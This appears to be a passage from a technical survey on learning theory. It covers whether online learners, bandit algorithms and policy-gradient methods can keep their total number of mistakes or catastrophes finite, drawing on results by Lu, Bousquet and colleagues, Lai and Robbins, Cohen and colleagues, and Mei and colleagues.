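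In most applications the truth does not change in response to the learner, so it is reasonable to fix the true hypothesis before the first round. Lu proves that some learner then has a finite mistake limit for each hypothesis, whatever the inputs, if and only if the class is a countable union of classes H₁, H₂, H₃, … whose Littlestone dimensions d₁, d₂, d₃, … are all finite. These dimensions may grow without limit along the list.

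Lu's algorithm runs a copy of the Standard Optimal Algorithm for each class on the list and counts the mistakes, e_n, that copy n would have made so far. In each round it follows the prediction of the copy with the lowest score e_n + n. The list may be infinite, but in round t the algorithm needs to check only the first t copies, because copy 1 has a score of at most t and every copy after the first t has a higher score.

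Suppose that the true hypothesis is in class k. Copy k makes at most d_k mistakes, so its score never exceeds d_k + k, and neither does the lowest score. The algorithm therefore never follows a copy numbered higher than d_k + k, and it permanently abandons any copy that has made more than d_k + k mistakes. This leaves at most d_k + k copies that can each mislead it about d_k + k times, which is how Lu gets the bound

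N ≤ (d_k + k)².

For k = 3 and d_k = 4, the bound is 49 mistakes. A closer count roughly halves the bound. The algorithm stops following copy n once e_n exceeds d_k + k − n, and adding up the mistakes this allows for each copy gives 28.

Conversely, if some learner has a finite mistake limit for each hypothesis, we can group the hypotheses by their limits. The group with limit n has Littlestone dimension at most n, and there is one group for each natural number, so the groups form the required list.

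Lu shows that the condition stays the same when the inputs are independent draws from a distribution unknown to the learner, rather than chosen by an opponent. If some sequence of inputs pushes the learner past its supposed limit on mistakes, a distribution that gives probability 1/2 to the first of those inputs, 1/4 to the second, and so on produces the same damaging stretch with positive probability.

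For thresholds at rational numbers between 0 and 1, a guarantee of finitely many mistakes depends on the true threshold being fixed in advance. The rational numbers can be listed, and each threshold forms its own class with Littlestone dimension 0, so by Lu's theorem some learner makes only finitely many mistakes whichever rational threshold is true. But the class of all these thresholds has an infinite Littlestone tree, because there is another rational number between any two. An opponent who never commits to a threshold can therefore force a mistake in every round while closing in on an irrational number.

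### Thresholds on an interval

The situation changes if the threshold may be any real number between 0 and 1. Let the inputs be independent and uniform on this interval. After n rounds the learner knows that the threshold lies between the largest input with label 0 and the smallest input with label 1. It can label every input outside this gap correctly, but inside the gap it has to guess unless it may abstain. A natural rule is to guess as if the threshold were at the midpoint of the gap.

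The resulting error can be calculated exactly if the threshold is also a uniform draw. The n inputs and the threshold cut the interval into n + 2 pieces with the same average length. The gap consists of the two pieces next to the threshold, so its average length is 2/(n + 2). The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap, which puts it at an average distance of a quarter of the gap from the midpoint. The next prediction is wrong if the next input falls between the midpoint and the threshold, so the probability of a mistake is

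1/(2(n + 2)).

For a fixed threshold away from the ends of the interval, the probability of a mistake in round n is about 1/(2n). Either way, the expected number of mistakes over T rounds grows like half of ln T. The exact formula gives 6.7 mistakes in a million rounds and 13.6 in a trillion.

No other way of guessing has a smaller average error over uniform thresholds. That doesn't show that any particular threshold leads to an infinite total, because each threshold could have a finite total while the average over all thresholds was infinite, as happened across runs with the shared draw.

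In *Prediction with Eventual Almost Sure Guarantees*, Wu and Santhanam (2020) consider inputs drawn independently from a distribution the learner knows. They show that a learner can make only finitely many mistakes almost surely, whichever hypothesis in the class is true, if and only if the class contains countably many effectively different hypotheses. Two hypotheses are effectively different if they disagree with positive probability on a random input.

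The proof starts with two hypotheses that disagree only on very rare inputs. The first i rounds will probably contain none of those inputs, so the learner has no evidence about which hypothesis is true. But one of them is certain to appear eventually, and the learner's prediction for it will be wrong under one of the two hypotheses. So if a learner guarantees that mistakes after round i are unlikely for every hypothesis in a group, any two different members of that group must disagree with at least some minimum probability. A group with this property can contain only countably many different hypotheses. If a learner makes only finitely many mistakes, the whole class can be split into countably many such groups, so it can contain only countably many effectively different hypotheses.

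There are uncountably many real thresholds, so no learner almost surely makes finitely many mistakes for every one of them. The theorem also implies that the set of thresholds for which any given learner almost surely makes finitely many mistakes is countable, because the learner succeeds on that whole set. A threshold drawn uniformly at random has probability zero of falling in a countable set, so for almost every threshold the learner has a positive chance of making infinitely many mistakes.

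Wu and Santhanam use the result to derive a limit on how accurate a classifier can be. A linear classifier in d dimensions divides the space with a flat boundary and labels the two sides differently. By standard theory, a learner can use m examples to find a classifier with error of order (log m)/m, except with probability of order 1/m². Suppose a better method reduced the error to order 1/(m log² m) with the same confidence. The probability of a mistake in round m + 1 would then be at most a constant times 1/(m log² m), plus a term of order 1/m² for the chance that the guarantee fails. Both terms are summable, so by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma the learner would almost surely make finitely many mistakes for every linear classifier. But there are uncountably many effectively different linear classifiers, so such a guarantee is impossible. The same reasoning excludes any other summable error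 guarantee that holds for the whole class.

Knowing the inputs in advance would not limit the learner to finitely many mistakes on real thresholds either. If the learner knows the next T inputs but not their labels, real thresholds can label them in at most T + 1 ways, so halving makes at most log₂(T + 1) mistakes, or 19 for a million inputs. Without that knowledge, an opponent could make the learner wrong in all million rounds. *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke and Wang, 2026) studies this kind of advance knowledge with possibly infinitely many labels. It shows that the number of mistakes on a given sequence stays bounded for some classes and grows like log T for others, including real thresholds. For the remaining classes, no learner can guarantee that the number of mistakes grows more slowly than T.

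A computer can store only finitely many numbers, which limits the total number of mistakes but makes almost no difference over any realistic run. If the threshold is one of 2⁶⁴ evenly spaced values, halving guarantees at most 64 mistakes. But the error still falls like 1/(2n) until the number of rounds is comparable to 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. The expected number of mistakes levels off at roughly 22, compared with 13.6 after a trillion rounds.

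A learner can sometimes make only finitely many errors even without feedback. Santhanam (2020), in *Prediction and Learning with eventual almost sure guarantees*, describes a problem that Thomas Cover studied in 1973. After each toss of a coin, the learner guesses whether the coin's probability of heads is rational, and it never finds out whether it was right. In phase n, the learner considers only the first n rationals on a list and the irrationals that are not too close to any rational. It enters the phase only once it has seen enough tosses to distinguish these two groups with an error probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. Since these error probabilities have a finite sum, only finitely many phases contain errors, with probability 1. The method works for every rational probability and for all irrational ones except a set of total length zero.

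### Three learning rates

Very few speeds of learning are possible, although the threshold examples suggest that the exact speed depends heavily on the class. Bousquet and colleagues assume that each round's input-label pair is drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. They study the learning curve, which is the expected probability of error after n examples. If the learner retrains on all past data in every round, this is the risk in round n + 1, and the learning curve sums to E[N].

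They call a class universally learnable at rate R if a single learner achieves an error of at most

C × R(cn)

for every distribution that fits the class, where the constants C and c may depend on the distribution. For any class with at least three hypotheses, they prove that the best possible rate takes one of three forms:

- It is exponential, e⁻ⁿ, if the class has no infinite Littlestone tree.
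- It is 1/n if there is an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree. In a VCL tree, the learner faces a longer batch of questions at each level, and every combination of answers is possible.
- It is arbitrarily slow if there is an infinite VCL tree. The error can still go to zero for each distribution, but no rate holds for all of them.

Exponential rates are summable, since the errors add up to at most C/(1 − e⁻ᶜ). The expected number of mistakes is therefore finite for every distribution that fits the class.

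The lower bound that Bousquet and colleagues prove for the rate 1/n holds for infinitely many n but not necessarily for all n, so it does not by itself show that the errors have an infinite sum. Errors of 1/n in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with none in between, would satisfy such a bound and add up to only 2. A distribution from *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* (2023) closes this gap. A fair coin toss at each level of an infinite Littlestone tree determines a path through it. The input at the top of the path has probability 1/2, the next one 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on, and the labels follow the path.

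Whenever a draw is deeper in the tree than all earlier ones, its label depends on a coin toss the learner has no information about, so every learner is wrong with probability 1/2, independently of what happened before. These draws never stop occurring, so by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma there are almost surely infinitely many mistakes. Since this is true when the path is random, it is also true for almost every fixed path. The expected number of unavoidable mistakes in T rounds is only about a quarter of log₂ T, or 5 in a million rounds and 10 in a trillion, but it grows without bound. The argument also covers the arbitrarily slow classes, because an infinite VCL tree always contains an infinite Littlestone tree: the learner can receive the questions in a batch one at a time. With independent draws, a learner can keep its total number of mistakes finite for every distribution that fits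 the class exactly when the class has no infinite Littlestone tree.

A distribution "fits the class" if hypotheses in the class can approximate it with arbitrarily small error. An irrational threshold therefore fits the class of rational thresholds, which explains the third row of the table.

| Problem | Littlestone dimension | Mistakes if the truth is a fixed member of the class | Universal rate |
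|---|---|---|---|
| One code opens the lock | 1 | at most 1 | exponential |
| Thresholds on the natural numbers | infinite | finite, with a limit for each threshold | exponential |
| Rational thresholds on [0,1] | infinite | finite, with a limit for each threshold | 1/n |
| Real thresholds on [0,1] | infinite | possibly infinite for all but countably many thresholds | 1/n |

Even where an exponential rate is possible, the choice of learner matters. If a learner makes finitely many mistakes on every sequence, then on random data it is only guaranteed to stop making mistakes eventually, and the average round of its last mistake may be very large or even infinite. Bousquet and colleagues solve this problem by splitting the data into batches, training a separate copy of the learner on each, and combining the copies' predictions by vote. They estimate from the data how long a batch has to be for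 the learner to end up with a perfect rule most of the time. The vote can fail only if an unusually large share of the copies fail, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of batches.

A learner that always picks some hypothesis consistent with its data has no such guarantee. Bousquet and colleagues construct a class whose optimal learning rate is exponential, but on which one such learner is arbitrarily slow because it keeps choosing hypotheses that fit the data so far and fail on inputs it has rarely seen.

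### Why a worst-case bound can hide a finite total

In traditional learning theory, the goal is usually a single error bound that holds for every distribution. For all but trivial classes, such a bound falls no faster than about 1/n, so its sum over n is infinite. The expected number of mistakes can still be finite.

Suppose two rules agree on every input except one, which appears with probability ε in each round. A learner that starts with the wrong rule makes exactly one mistake, the first time that input appears. The probability that the mistake happens in round n + 1 is ε(1 − ε)ⁿ, and these probabilities add up to 1 for every positive ε.

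A worst-case bound must hold in each round for the ε most likely to cause a mistake in that round. For round n + 1 that is ε = 1/(n + 1), which gives a probability of about 0.37/n when n is large. These worst cases add up to about 6 expected mistakes in a million rounds and infinitely many in an unlimited run, but no single ε ever leads to more than one. The sum is larger because the worst ε changes from round to round, even though the bound is correct in each one.

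Natural-number thresholds behave similarly. The error falls exponentially for every fixed distribution, but the worst-case error over all distributions at each n falls only like 1/n. For real thresholds, some individual distributions have infinite totals. A designer who has only a worst-case bound of order 1/n needs to analyze the fixed problem to tell which situation applies.

### Solomonoff's bound on squared errors

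So far the input has determined the label. When outcomes are random, a learner can at best predict their probabilities. Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that gives each hypothesis in a list a prior weight, with more weight for shorter descriptions. The learner predicts with the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

Let e_t be the difference between the learner's probability for the outcome 1 in round t and the true probability. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the true hypothesis has prior weight w, then the expected sum of the squared differences over an unlimited run satisfies

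E[e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + …] ≤ ½ ln(1/w).

For a hypothesis whose shortest description takes 100 bits, w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the limit is about 35. The limit holds because the weighted average gives every sequence of outcomes at least w times its true probability, so the learner's total disadvantage, measured by the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the learner's, can never exceed ln(1/w). In each round, a difference of e_t adds at least 2e_t² to that disadvantage.

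Solomonoff's bound limits the sum of the squared differences, which can be finite even when the sum of the differences themselves is infinite. For example, if e_t is t^(−0.6), the squares are t^(−1.2) and add up to about 5.6. The differences add up to about 626 in a million rounds and about 158,000 in a trillion, and their sum grows without limit. So if the excess risk in a round is proportional to e_t, the bound does not ensure that the expected number of catastrophes is finite. If the squares add up to S, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies only that the differences over T rounds add up to at most √(ST).

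The distinction disappears when the true hypothesis predicts every outcome with certainty. The plain sum is then at most ln(1/w). A learner that always predicts the label with more total weight makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, because each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. With equal weights, this is the halving bound.

For a countable list of single hypotheses, weighted voting can guarantee far fewer mistakes than Lu's general algorithm. If the kth hypothesis has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), the weights add up to 1, and the learner makes at most 19 mistakes when the thousandth hypothesis is true. The bound for Lu's algorithm, (d_k + k)², allows a million. Lu's algorithm is more general, though, because each place on its list can hold an entire uncountable class, such as all planes through the origin.

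### When no hypothesis fits

The finite mistake limits above all require the true rule to belong to the class. Otherwise, a learner can only aim to do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the class. Its regret is how many more mistakes it makes than that hypothesis. Lu shows that regret of order √T is unavoidable whenever the class contains at least two different hypotheses.

The proof uses one input, two hypotheses (one always predicts 0, the other always predicts 1), and labels from a fair coin. Every learner makes T/2 mistakes on average over T rounds. One label usually comes up slightly more often than the other, and the hypothesis that always predicts it makes about 0.4√T fewer mistakes than the learner on average. After a million rounds, the learner has made an average of 500,000 mistakes, about 400 more than the better hypothesis. This difference, the regret, is small compared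 with T, but both the regret and the number of mistakes grow without bound as T increases.

Lu also gives an algorithm whose regret stays close to this order for any countable union of classes with finite Littlestone dimension. Ignoring some logarithmic factors, its regret against a hypothesis in class n is of order (√d_n + log n)√T. For all other classes, no learner can guarantee regret of order T^(1−ε) for any positive ε, even with a separate constant for each hypothesis. These bounds are useful when each mistake does little harm, but much less useful for catastrophes, because even a learner with zero regret would make as many mistakes as the best hypothesis.

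A learner can still make only finitely many mistakes when no hypothesis fits the data perfectly, as long as the best one eventually stops being wrong. Suppose the best of finitely many hypotheses is wrong L times in total. The learner can use halving and restore the full list whenever it runs out of hypotheses. At each restart, every hypothesis has been wrong at least once since the last restart, so there can be at most L restarts. With a million hypotheses and L = 3, the learner makes at most 79 mistakes.

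### What a limit of d mistakes permits

A guarantee of at most d mistakes still allows d catastrophes, and 19 may be too many. If a mistake ends the run, the guarantee is even less useful, because the system may not survive to use what it learned. The mistakes can also come late. In the example of two rules that differ on one input, the single mistake occurs on average in round one billion if ε is 10⁻⁹. The guarantee also doesn't show whether the last mistake has already happened.

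A deterministic learner can be guaranteed to make no mistakes only if the Littlestone dimension is 0, which means that all the hypotheses agree on every input and there is nothing to learn from the labels. If two hypotheses disagree on some input, an opponent can present that input in round 1, and whichever label the learner predicts will be wrong under one of them.

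## Learning by trying actions: why exploration resists a finite total

In the prediction problems above, the learner saw the true label whatever it predicted. A learner that acts usually gets less information. A doctor who prescribes one drug doesn't find out how the patient would have fared on another. The standard model is the bandit problem, in which the learner takes one of k actions each round and sees only that action's result. Each action's results are independent draws from a fixed distribution that the learner doesn't know.

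Suppose that catastrophes are survivable and that four things are true:

- The learner can find out how good or dangerous an action is only by taking it.
- In every problem it might face, the learner must end up taking the best action nearly all the time.
- Bad luck can make the best action look bad, so the learner has to keep retrying actions that look bad.
- One of the bad actions causes a catastrophe with the same probability q each time.

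The learner then takes the dangerous action infinitely often. Each time adds q to the expected total, so E[N] is infinite. The endless retrying needs no separate assumption, because the learner must succeed in every problem and can get information about an action only by trying it.

### Random exploration at a falling rate

A learner chooses between two actions with success rates of 0.5 and 0.4. It tries each once. From round 3 on, it explores with probability ε_t by picking an action at random, and otherwise takes the action with the higher observed success rate. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the better action fails on its first try and the worse one succeeds. The better action then has an observed success rate of zero, while the worse one's observed rate always stays above zero, so the learner can return to the better action only by exploring.

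If the ε_t are summable, the learner may never explore. The probability of this is the product of the factors 1 − ε_t, which is positive for the same reason that a system with summable hazards may survive forever. With ε_t = 1/(t + 1)², it is 3/4, so the learner takes the worse action forever in at least 15% of runs. Never exploring is no safer if the worse action is also the dangerous one. With q = 1%, those runs alone contribute 1,500 expected catastrophes in a million rounds, and the expected total grows in proportion to the length of the run.

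If the ε_t have an infinite sum, the learner explores each action infinitely often, by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma. Its observed success rates then converge to the true ones, but it also retries the dangerous action infinitely often. Every sequence ε_t has either a finite or an infinite sum, so no choice both guarantees this convergence and limits the dangerous action to finitely many tries.

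With the slow schedule ε_t = 1/t, exploration causes only about 0.06 expected catastrophes in a million rounds at q = 1%, but it also gives each action only about six random tries in that time. The learner must try each action nearly 200 times before the true difference of 0.1 is twice the typical error in the observed difference. Until then, the learner may take the worse action because it looks better, and those rounds carry the same risk as exploration.

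### The Lai–Robbins bound

A cleverer learner could decide when to explore from the results so far. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins found a limit that applies to all such methods. They considered learners whose expected regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T in every problem of a given class. For success rates a and b, with a below b, define

d(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

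This is the average evidence, measured as a logarithm of a likelihood ratio, that one try of the worse action gives against the hypothesis that its success rate is really b. If the class contains all pairs of success rates, the expected number of times the learner takes the worse action in T rounds is, for large T, at least about

ln T / d(a, b).

For rates of 0.4 and 0.5, d is about 0.0201, so the learner must take the worse action about 50 ln T times, or about 690 times in a million rounds and 1,370 times in a trillion. Suppose that one in sixty of the worse action's failures is a catastrophe, so q is 1%, and that the learner counts catastrophes like any other failure. The expected number of catastrophes is then about 7 in a million rounds and 14 in a trillion. The bound is asymptotic, so these figures indicate scale and are not strict minimums for each T.

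To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose a learner took the worse action only half as often, about 25 ln T times. Imagine a second problem in which that action's success rate is slightly above 0.5, so that it is now the best, and everything else is the same. Only tries of that action can tell the two problems apart. After 25 ln T tries, the evidence against the second problem is a likelihood ratio of about

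exp(0.0201 × 25 ln T) ≈ √T.

A history typical of the first problem therefore has probability of order 1/√T in the second. In nearly all T rounds of such a history, the learner fails to choose the action that is now best, so the expected number of wrong choices is of order √T. The assumption about regret rules out such growth, as a power of T. The same contradiction follows with any fraction below one in place of a half.

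The logarithm arises because the learner must keep retrying in case it faces the second problem. If it could rule that problem out in advance, it could stop.

### Giving up on an action, and knowing when to stop

The simplest way to stop retrying is to abandon an action permanently after it causes one catastrophe. Each of the k actions can then cause at most one, so the total number of catastrophes N is at most k in every run, whatever the probabilities. In the example, the learner takes the dangerous action about 100 times on average before abandoning it, unless it stops choosing it sooner. The expected number of catastrophes from that action never exceeds 1. Without the rule, the expected number is 7 after a million rounds and grows without limit.

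This rule drops the requirement that the learner find the best action in every problem. If the best action causes a catastrophe once in a million rounds, a learner that keeps using it will eventually discard it too. If every action has some fixed positive risk, the learner will eventually discard them all. So the rule suits problems in which at least one acceptable action is perfectly safe. The limit on catastrophes also depends on the learner's ability to recognise the same action when it comes up again. If ten actions are available in each of a thousand situations, and the learner cannot transfer lessons between situations, it may have 10,000 catastrophes. The rule does not help against terminal catastrophes. To avoid those, the learner needs some knowledge before it acts, such as which actions are safe to explore.

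With other kinds of prior knowledge, a learner can keep the total finite without giving up the best action. Suppose it knows that the best action succeeds half the time and the other at most 40% of the time, but not which is which. In each round it takes an action whose observed success rate is above 0.45. If there is none, it takes each action once. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the chance that the worse action's observed rate is 0.45 or more after m tries is at most exp(−0.005m). These chances add up to less than 200. The learner also takes the worse action whenever neither observed rate is above 0.45. This happens only when the better action's observed rate is 0.45 or less, and the same calculation limits the expected number of such occasions to 200.

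The learner therefore tries the worse action at most about 400 times in expectation over an unlimited run, which gives at most about 4 expected catastrophes at q = 1%. The Lai–Robbins argument does not apply here because it requires a second problem in which the other action is best and the first action behaves exactly as before, and this prior knowledge rules out any such problem. If the learner has settled on the action that succeeds half the time, each further try adds evidence that it chose correctly, at no extra risk.

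*Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet, 2013) and *Bounded Regret for Finite-Armed Structured Bandits* (Lattimore and Munos, 2014) study such exceptions. In a structured bandit, the learner knows some relation between the actions, so the results of one may carry information about another. *Crush Optimism with Pessimism* (2020) points out that some standard methods that achieve the best possible logarithmic growth in structured problems rely on forced sampling, which makes the learner keep trying every action on a schedule. These methods cannot achieve bounded regret even where the structure would allow it.

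Partial knowledge of the problem may reduce regret without making its total finite. In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) considers two actions with normally distributed rewards of variance 1. A learner tuned to the difference Δ between their average rewards can reduce its regret to about ln T/(2Δ). This is a quarter of the Lai–Robbins figure, 2 ln T/Δ, which doesn't apply because the tuning uses knowledge of Δ. But the regret still grows logarithmically, and Lattimore notes that this result is the best possible in that setting.

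### Environments that can hide anything

A bandit problem is a mild environment, since each action has the same effect whenever the learner takes it. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study learners that must cope with any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an environment may change its rules over time, respond to the whole history, or contain traps the learner cannot escape.

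A learner's performance is measured by its value, which is the expected future reward from the present moment on, with later rewards discounted and the result scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A learner is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its value almost surely approaches the best value attainable from its current position. This requirement is weak in one respect, because a learner that has fallen into a trap still counts as optimal if it does as well as it can from there. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the difference between the learner's value and the best attainable value, averaged over time, approach zero.

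The main theorem assumes that the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning no way of acting whose value approaches the maximum. Under that assumption, for any event, such as the learner's destruction, a strongly asymptotically optimal learner almost surely either causes the event or eventually loses access to it. An event remains accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action, lasting a fixed number of rounds, would cause it with at least some fixed probability.

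The proof shows that the learner must try every course of action infinitely often if the situation for it keeps recurring. Suppose the learner tried one such course of action only n times. Then consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until attempt n + 1 and gives the maximum reward forever after it. The learner never makes that attempt, so it behaves the same way in both environments. In the second, the best attainable value is 1 every time the situation recurs, but the learner's own value doesn't approach 1. The learner is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, although the second environment is computable and so one that it has to handle.

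If each attempt destroys the learner with probability at least c > 0, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − c)ⁿ, which goes to zero. If a course of action instead always has at least probability c of causing a survivable catastrophe, and the situation that calls for it keeps recurring forever, the conditional risks have an infinite sum. By Lévy's result, infinitely many catastrophes then occur almost surely.

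When the event is destruction, Cohen and colleagues call losing access to it "incapacitation", because a real-world agent with no means of harming itself can do very little. They acknowledge that the word wouldn't suit a chess program, which never had such means. The theorem therefore predicts disaster only in environments where a real chance of disaster keeps recurring. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weakly asymptotically optimal learners and opportunities that recur with positive frequency.

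The result also covers learners that have already been proposed, such as Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to gain more information. Learners with simpler exploration may fail to meet the standard. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an environment that reveals some of its behaviour only at exponentially spaced times. If these are rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the learner explores in round t with probability 1/t, its chances of exploring in those rounds are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The chance that it explores in none of them is about 29%.

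A learner may reasonably decide to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions, one of which always gives a reward of 1/2. The other has a prior probability of one half of giving 0 forever; otherwise, it gives 0 up to some unknown round and 1 from then on. A Bayesian learner with a discount factor of 0.9 explores at first, because trying the second action in the first round raises the learner's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if a try in round 100 still gives 0, the probability that the action will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the learner settles for 1/2 permanently, accepting a chance of about 1% that it will miss something better forever. Stopping is even more attractive when exploration can also destroy the learner.

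### How fast a learner can commit to an action

Many practical systems have no separate exploration schedule. They sample actions from probabilities that they adjust as they learn, so exploration fades as one action becomes more likely. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) examines how fast it can safely fade.

They study learners that keep a weight for each action and choose an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its weight, a rule known as softmax. After each round, the learner adjusts the weights to increase its expected reward. Let π be the probability of the action it took, r the reward, and η the learning rate. Three methods differ in the size of the adjustment:

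- The softmax gradient raises the weight of the action taken by ηr(1 − π) and slightly lowers the others.
- The natural gradient raises that weight by ηr/π.
- The normalised gradient moves the weights in the same direction as the softmax gradient but always by the same distance.

To compare them, Mei and colleagues suppose that the learner happens to sample the same action a in every round, and ask how quickly it commits to that action. Let u_t be the total probability the learner still gives to all other actions in round t. The committal rate is the largest exponent α (strictly, the supremum) for which t^α × u_t stays bounded. The rate is 2 if u_t falls like 1/t² and infinite if u_t falls exponentially.

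For the softmax gradient, the committal rate is 1. With two actions, each selection of a increases the difference between the weights by 2ηr × u_t. When u_t is small, 1/u_t is roughly the exponential of that difference, so it grows by about 2ηr per round. It follows that

u_t ≈ 1/(2ηrt).

The natural gradient increases the weight of a by at least ηr each time, however committed the learner already is, so u_t falls exponentially.

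The chance that the learner really does take action a in every round is the infinite product

(1 − u_1)(1 − u_2)(1 − u_3) …

If the committal rate is above 1, u_t is at most a constant times 1/t^α for some α above 1, so the u_t have a finite sum and the product is positive. If a is a bad action, the learner then has a positive chance of taking it forever. Almost sure success therefore requires a committal rate of at most 1 for every bad action. Under the softmax gradient, u_t falls like 1/t and the product is zero, so the learner will eventually take another action.

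Suppose two actions start with equal weights, η = 1, and the worse action always gives a reward of 0.5. If the natural-gradient learner takes the worse action every time, that action's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.84, 0.91, 0.94 and so on, and the product of all these probabilities is about 0.24. The learner therefore never tries the better action in nearly a quarter of runs. If the worse action also has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that doesn't affect its reward, those runs alone add at least 2,400 to the expected number of catastrophes over a million rounds.

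A committal rate of 1 doesn't determine whether a sequence is summable. Both 1/(t ln t) and 1/(t ln² t) have this rate, but only the second has a finite sum. A learner whose u_t falls like 1/(t ln² t) satisfies the necessary condition and can still repeat a bad action forever. Permanent repetition has probability zero exactly when the u_t have an infinite sum, assuming no u_t equals 1.

### The trade-off between speed and certainty

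A learner would ideally commit quickly to the best action and slowly to all others. But before it knows which is which, it may have to treat them alike. Mei and colleagues prove a trade-off theorem for learners that meet two conditions. The best action has the same committal rate as at least one bad action, and no history gives the best action a higher probability than the history in which the learner takes it every time. Such a learner can have at most one of these properties:

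- It almost surely converges to the best action.
- With positive probability, it converges to some single action faster than 1/t.

A learner that is certain to converge to the best action does so at a rate no better than 1/t. A learner that can converge faster risks settling permanently on a bad action, because fast convergence requires a high committal rate for the best action, and at least one bad action then has the same high rate.

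Lévy's result extends this to finite totals, with summability in place of the exponent. Suppose first that if the learner always took the best action, its probabilities u_t of choosing another action would have an infinite sum. In every other history, its probabilities of choosing an action other than the best are at least as large, so their sum is also infinite and the learner almost surely takes bad actions infinitely often. Suppose instead that the probabilities u_t of switching to another action are summable, both when the learner has always taken the best action and when it has always taken some particular bad action. The learner then has a positive chance of taking that bad action forever. In both cases, it cannot be certain of making only finitely many bad choices. E[N] is therefore infinite when there are two actions and the worse one has a fixed risk q.

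The next table compares the three methods as Mei and colleagues describe them. An exact gradient uses the rewards of all actions in every round, while a sampled gradient uses only the reward of the action the learner took.

| Method | Shortfall with exact gradients | Committal rate | Outcome with sampled gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax gradient | falls like 1/t | 1 | converges to the best action |
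| Natural gradient | falls exponentially | infinite | may settle on a bad action forever |
| Normalised gradient | falls exponentially | infinite | may settle on a bad action forever |

The methods that learn fastest from full information can thus fail permanently when they have to gather the information themselves. Mei and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why popular training methods related to the natural gradient, such as PPO, give very different results with different random seeds. They recommend doing several independent runs and picking the best. That makes sense in a simulator, but in the real world any catastrophes in the discarded runs would still have happened.

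A low committal rate doesn't guarantee success. A learner that never changes its weights has a committal rate of zero for every action but learns nothing.

A learner with the right prior knowledge can avoid the trade-off. Suppose it knows a number b between the best reward and the second-best, and changes the weight of the action it took in proportion to r − b. Taking the best action then always raises its probability, while taking any other action lowers that action's probability. The committal rate is infinite for the best action and zero for the rest, and the learner converges exponentially fast with probability 1. Like the threshold of 0.45 in the bandit example, this "oracle baseline" lets the learner judge an action by its own results, without comparing it with actions it has not tried enough.

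The theorem assumes that the learner observes rewards without noise, which Mei and colleagues call a significant limitation. Under that assumption, a learner that remembers each action's reward could try all k actions once and then always choose the best, making at most k − 1 bad choices. So the trade-off comes from how these gradient methods select actions and update their weights. The Lai–Robbins bound comes instead from the difficulty of estimating averages from noisy results, and it applies to learners of every kind.

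### Gradient learners with noisy rewards

Later papers extended the analysis of the softmax gradient to noisy rewards. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) showed that a learner with a small constant learning rate almost surely converges to the best action. The random updates shrink as the learner becomes more committed, so the learning rate does not need to decay. But the probability of an action never falls faster than about 1/t, and the learner almost surely takes every action infinitely often. If one action has a fixed positive risk q of catastrophe each time it is taken, there will almost surely be infinitely many catastrophes.

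*Small steps no more* (2025), by several of the same researchers, removes the restriction to small learning rates. If no two actions have the same average reward, the learner almost surely converges to the best one at any constant learning rate. An intermediate result is that the learner takes at least two actions infinitely often.

That proof applies Lévy's result to the choice of actions. Suppose action i were the only one the learner took infinitely often. The probabilities of all the other actions, summed over time, would then be finite. Since the updates to the weights are proportional to those probabilities whenever the learner takes action i, all the weights would stay bounded. But with bounded weights, every action's probability stays above some fixed positive number, so its sum over time is infinite, which is a contradiction. With two actions, one of which is dangerous, the learner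 is therefore certain to take the dangerous one infinitely often.

Almost sure convergence can also take a very long time. The paper reports simulations with four actions whose average rewards are 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, with ten runs of a million rounds for each learning rate. At learning rates of 1 and 10, all runs quickly came close to the best action. At the end, one of the ten runs was still far from it at a learning rate of 100, and three were at 1,000. If a run spends a million rounds on an action with q = 1%, the expected number of catastrophes is about 10,000, even if the run is certain to recover eventually.

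Such runs can make expected regret much larger than typical regret, just as a few runs with enormous numbers of failures made the expected total infinite in the shared-draw example. For two actions, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, find a sharp threshold for the constant learning rate, proportional to the difference between the actions' average rewards. Expected regret is logarithmic in every problem if the rate is below this threshold, but grows like a power of T in some problems if the rate is above it. The designer must therefore know or estimate the difference that the learner is supposed to discover in order to choose a constant rate that guarantees logarithmic regret. With more actions, the rate must also fall in inverse proportion to their number.

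Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, reports that the same group found a small error in the 2023 proof of logarithmic regret, and that a corrected version would probably give a power of the logarithm. He proves his own bound, which is logarithmic apart from its dependence on the learning rate. How small the learning rate must be depends on both the differences in reward and the horizon T. With two actions that differ by 0.1 and a horizon of a million rounds, it must be below about 0.00006. At that rate, the bound on regret is about 330,000, leaving out a constant factor. The largest possible regret is only 100,000, so the logarithmic bound may give little information about the first million rounds.

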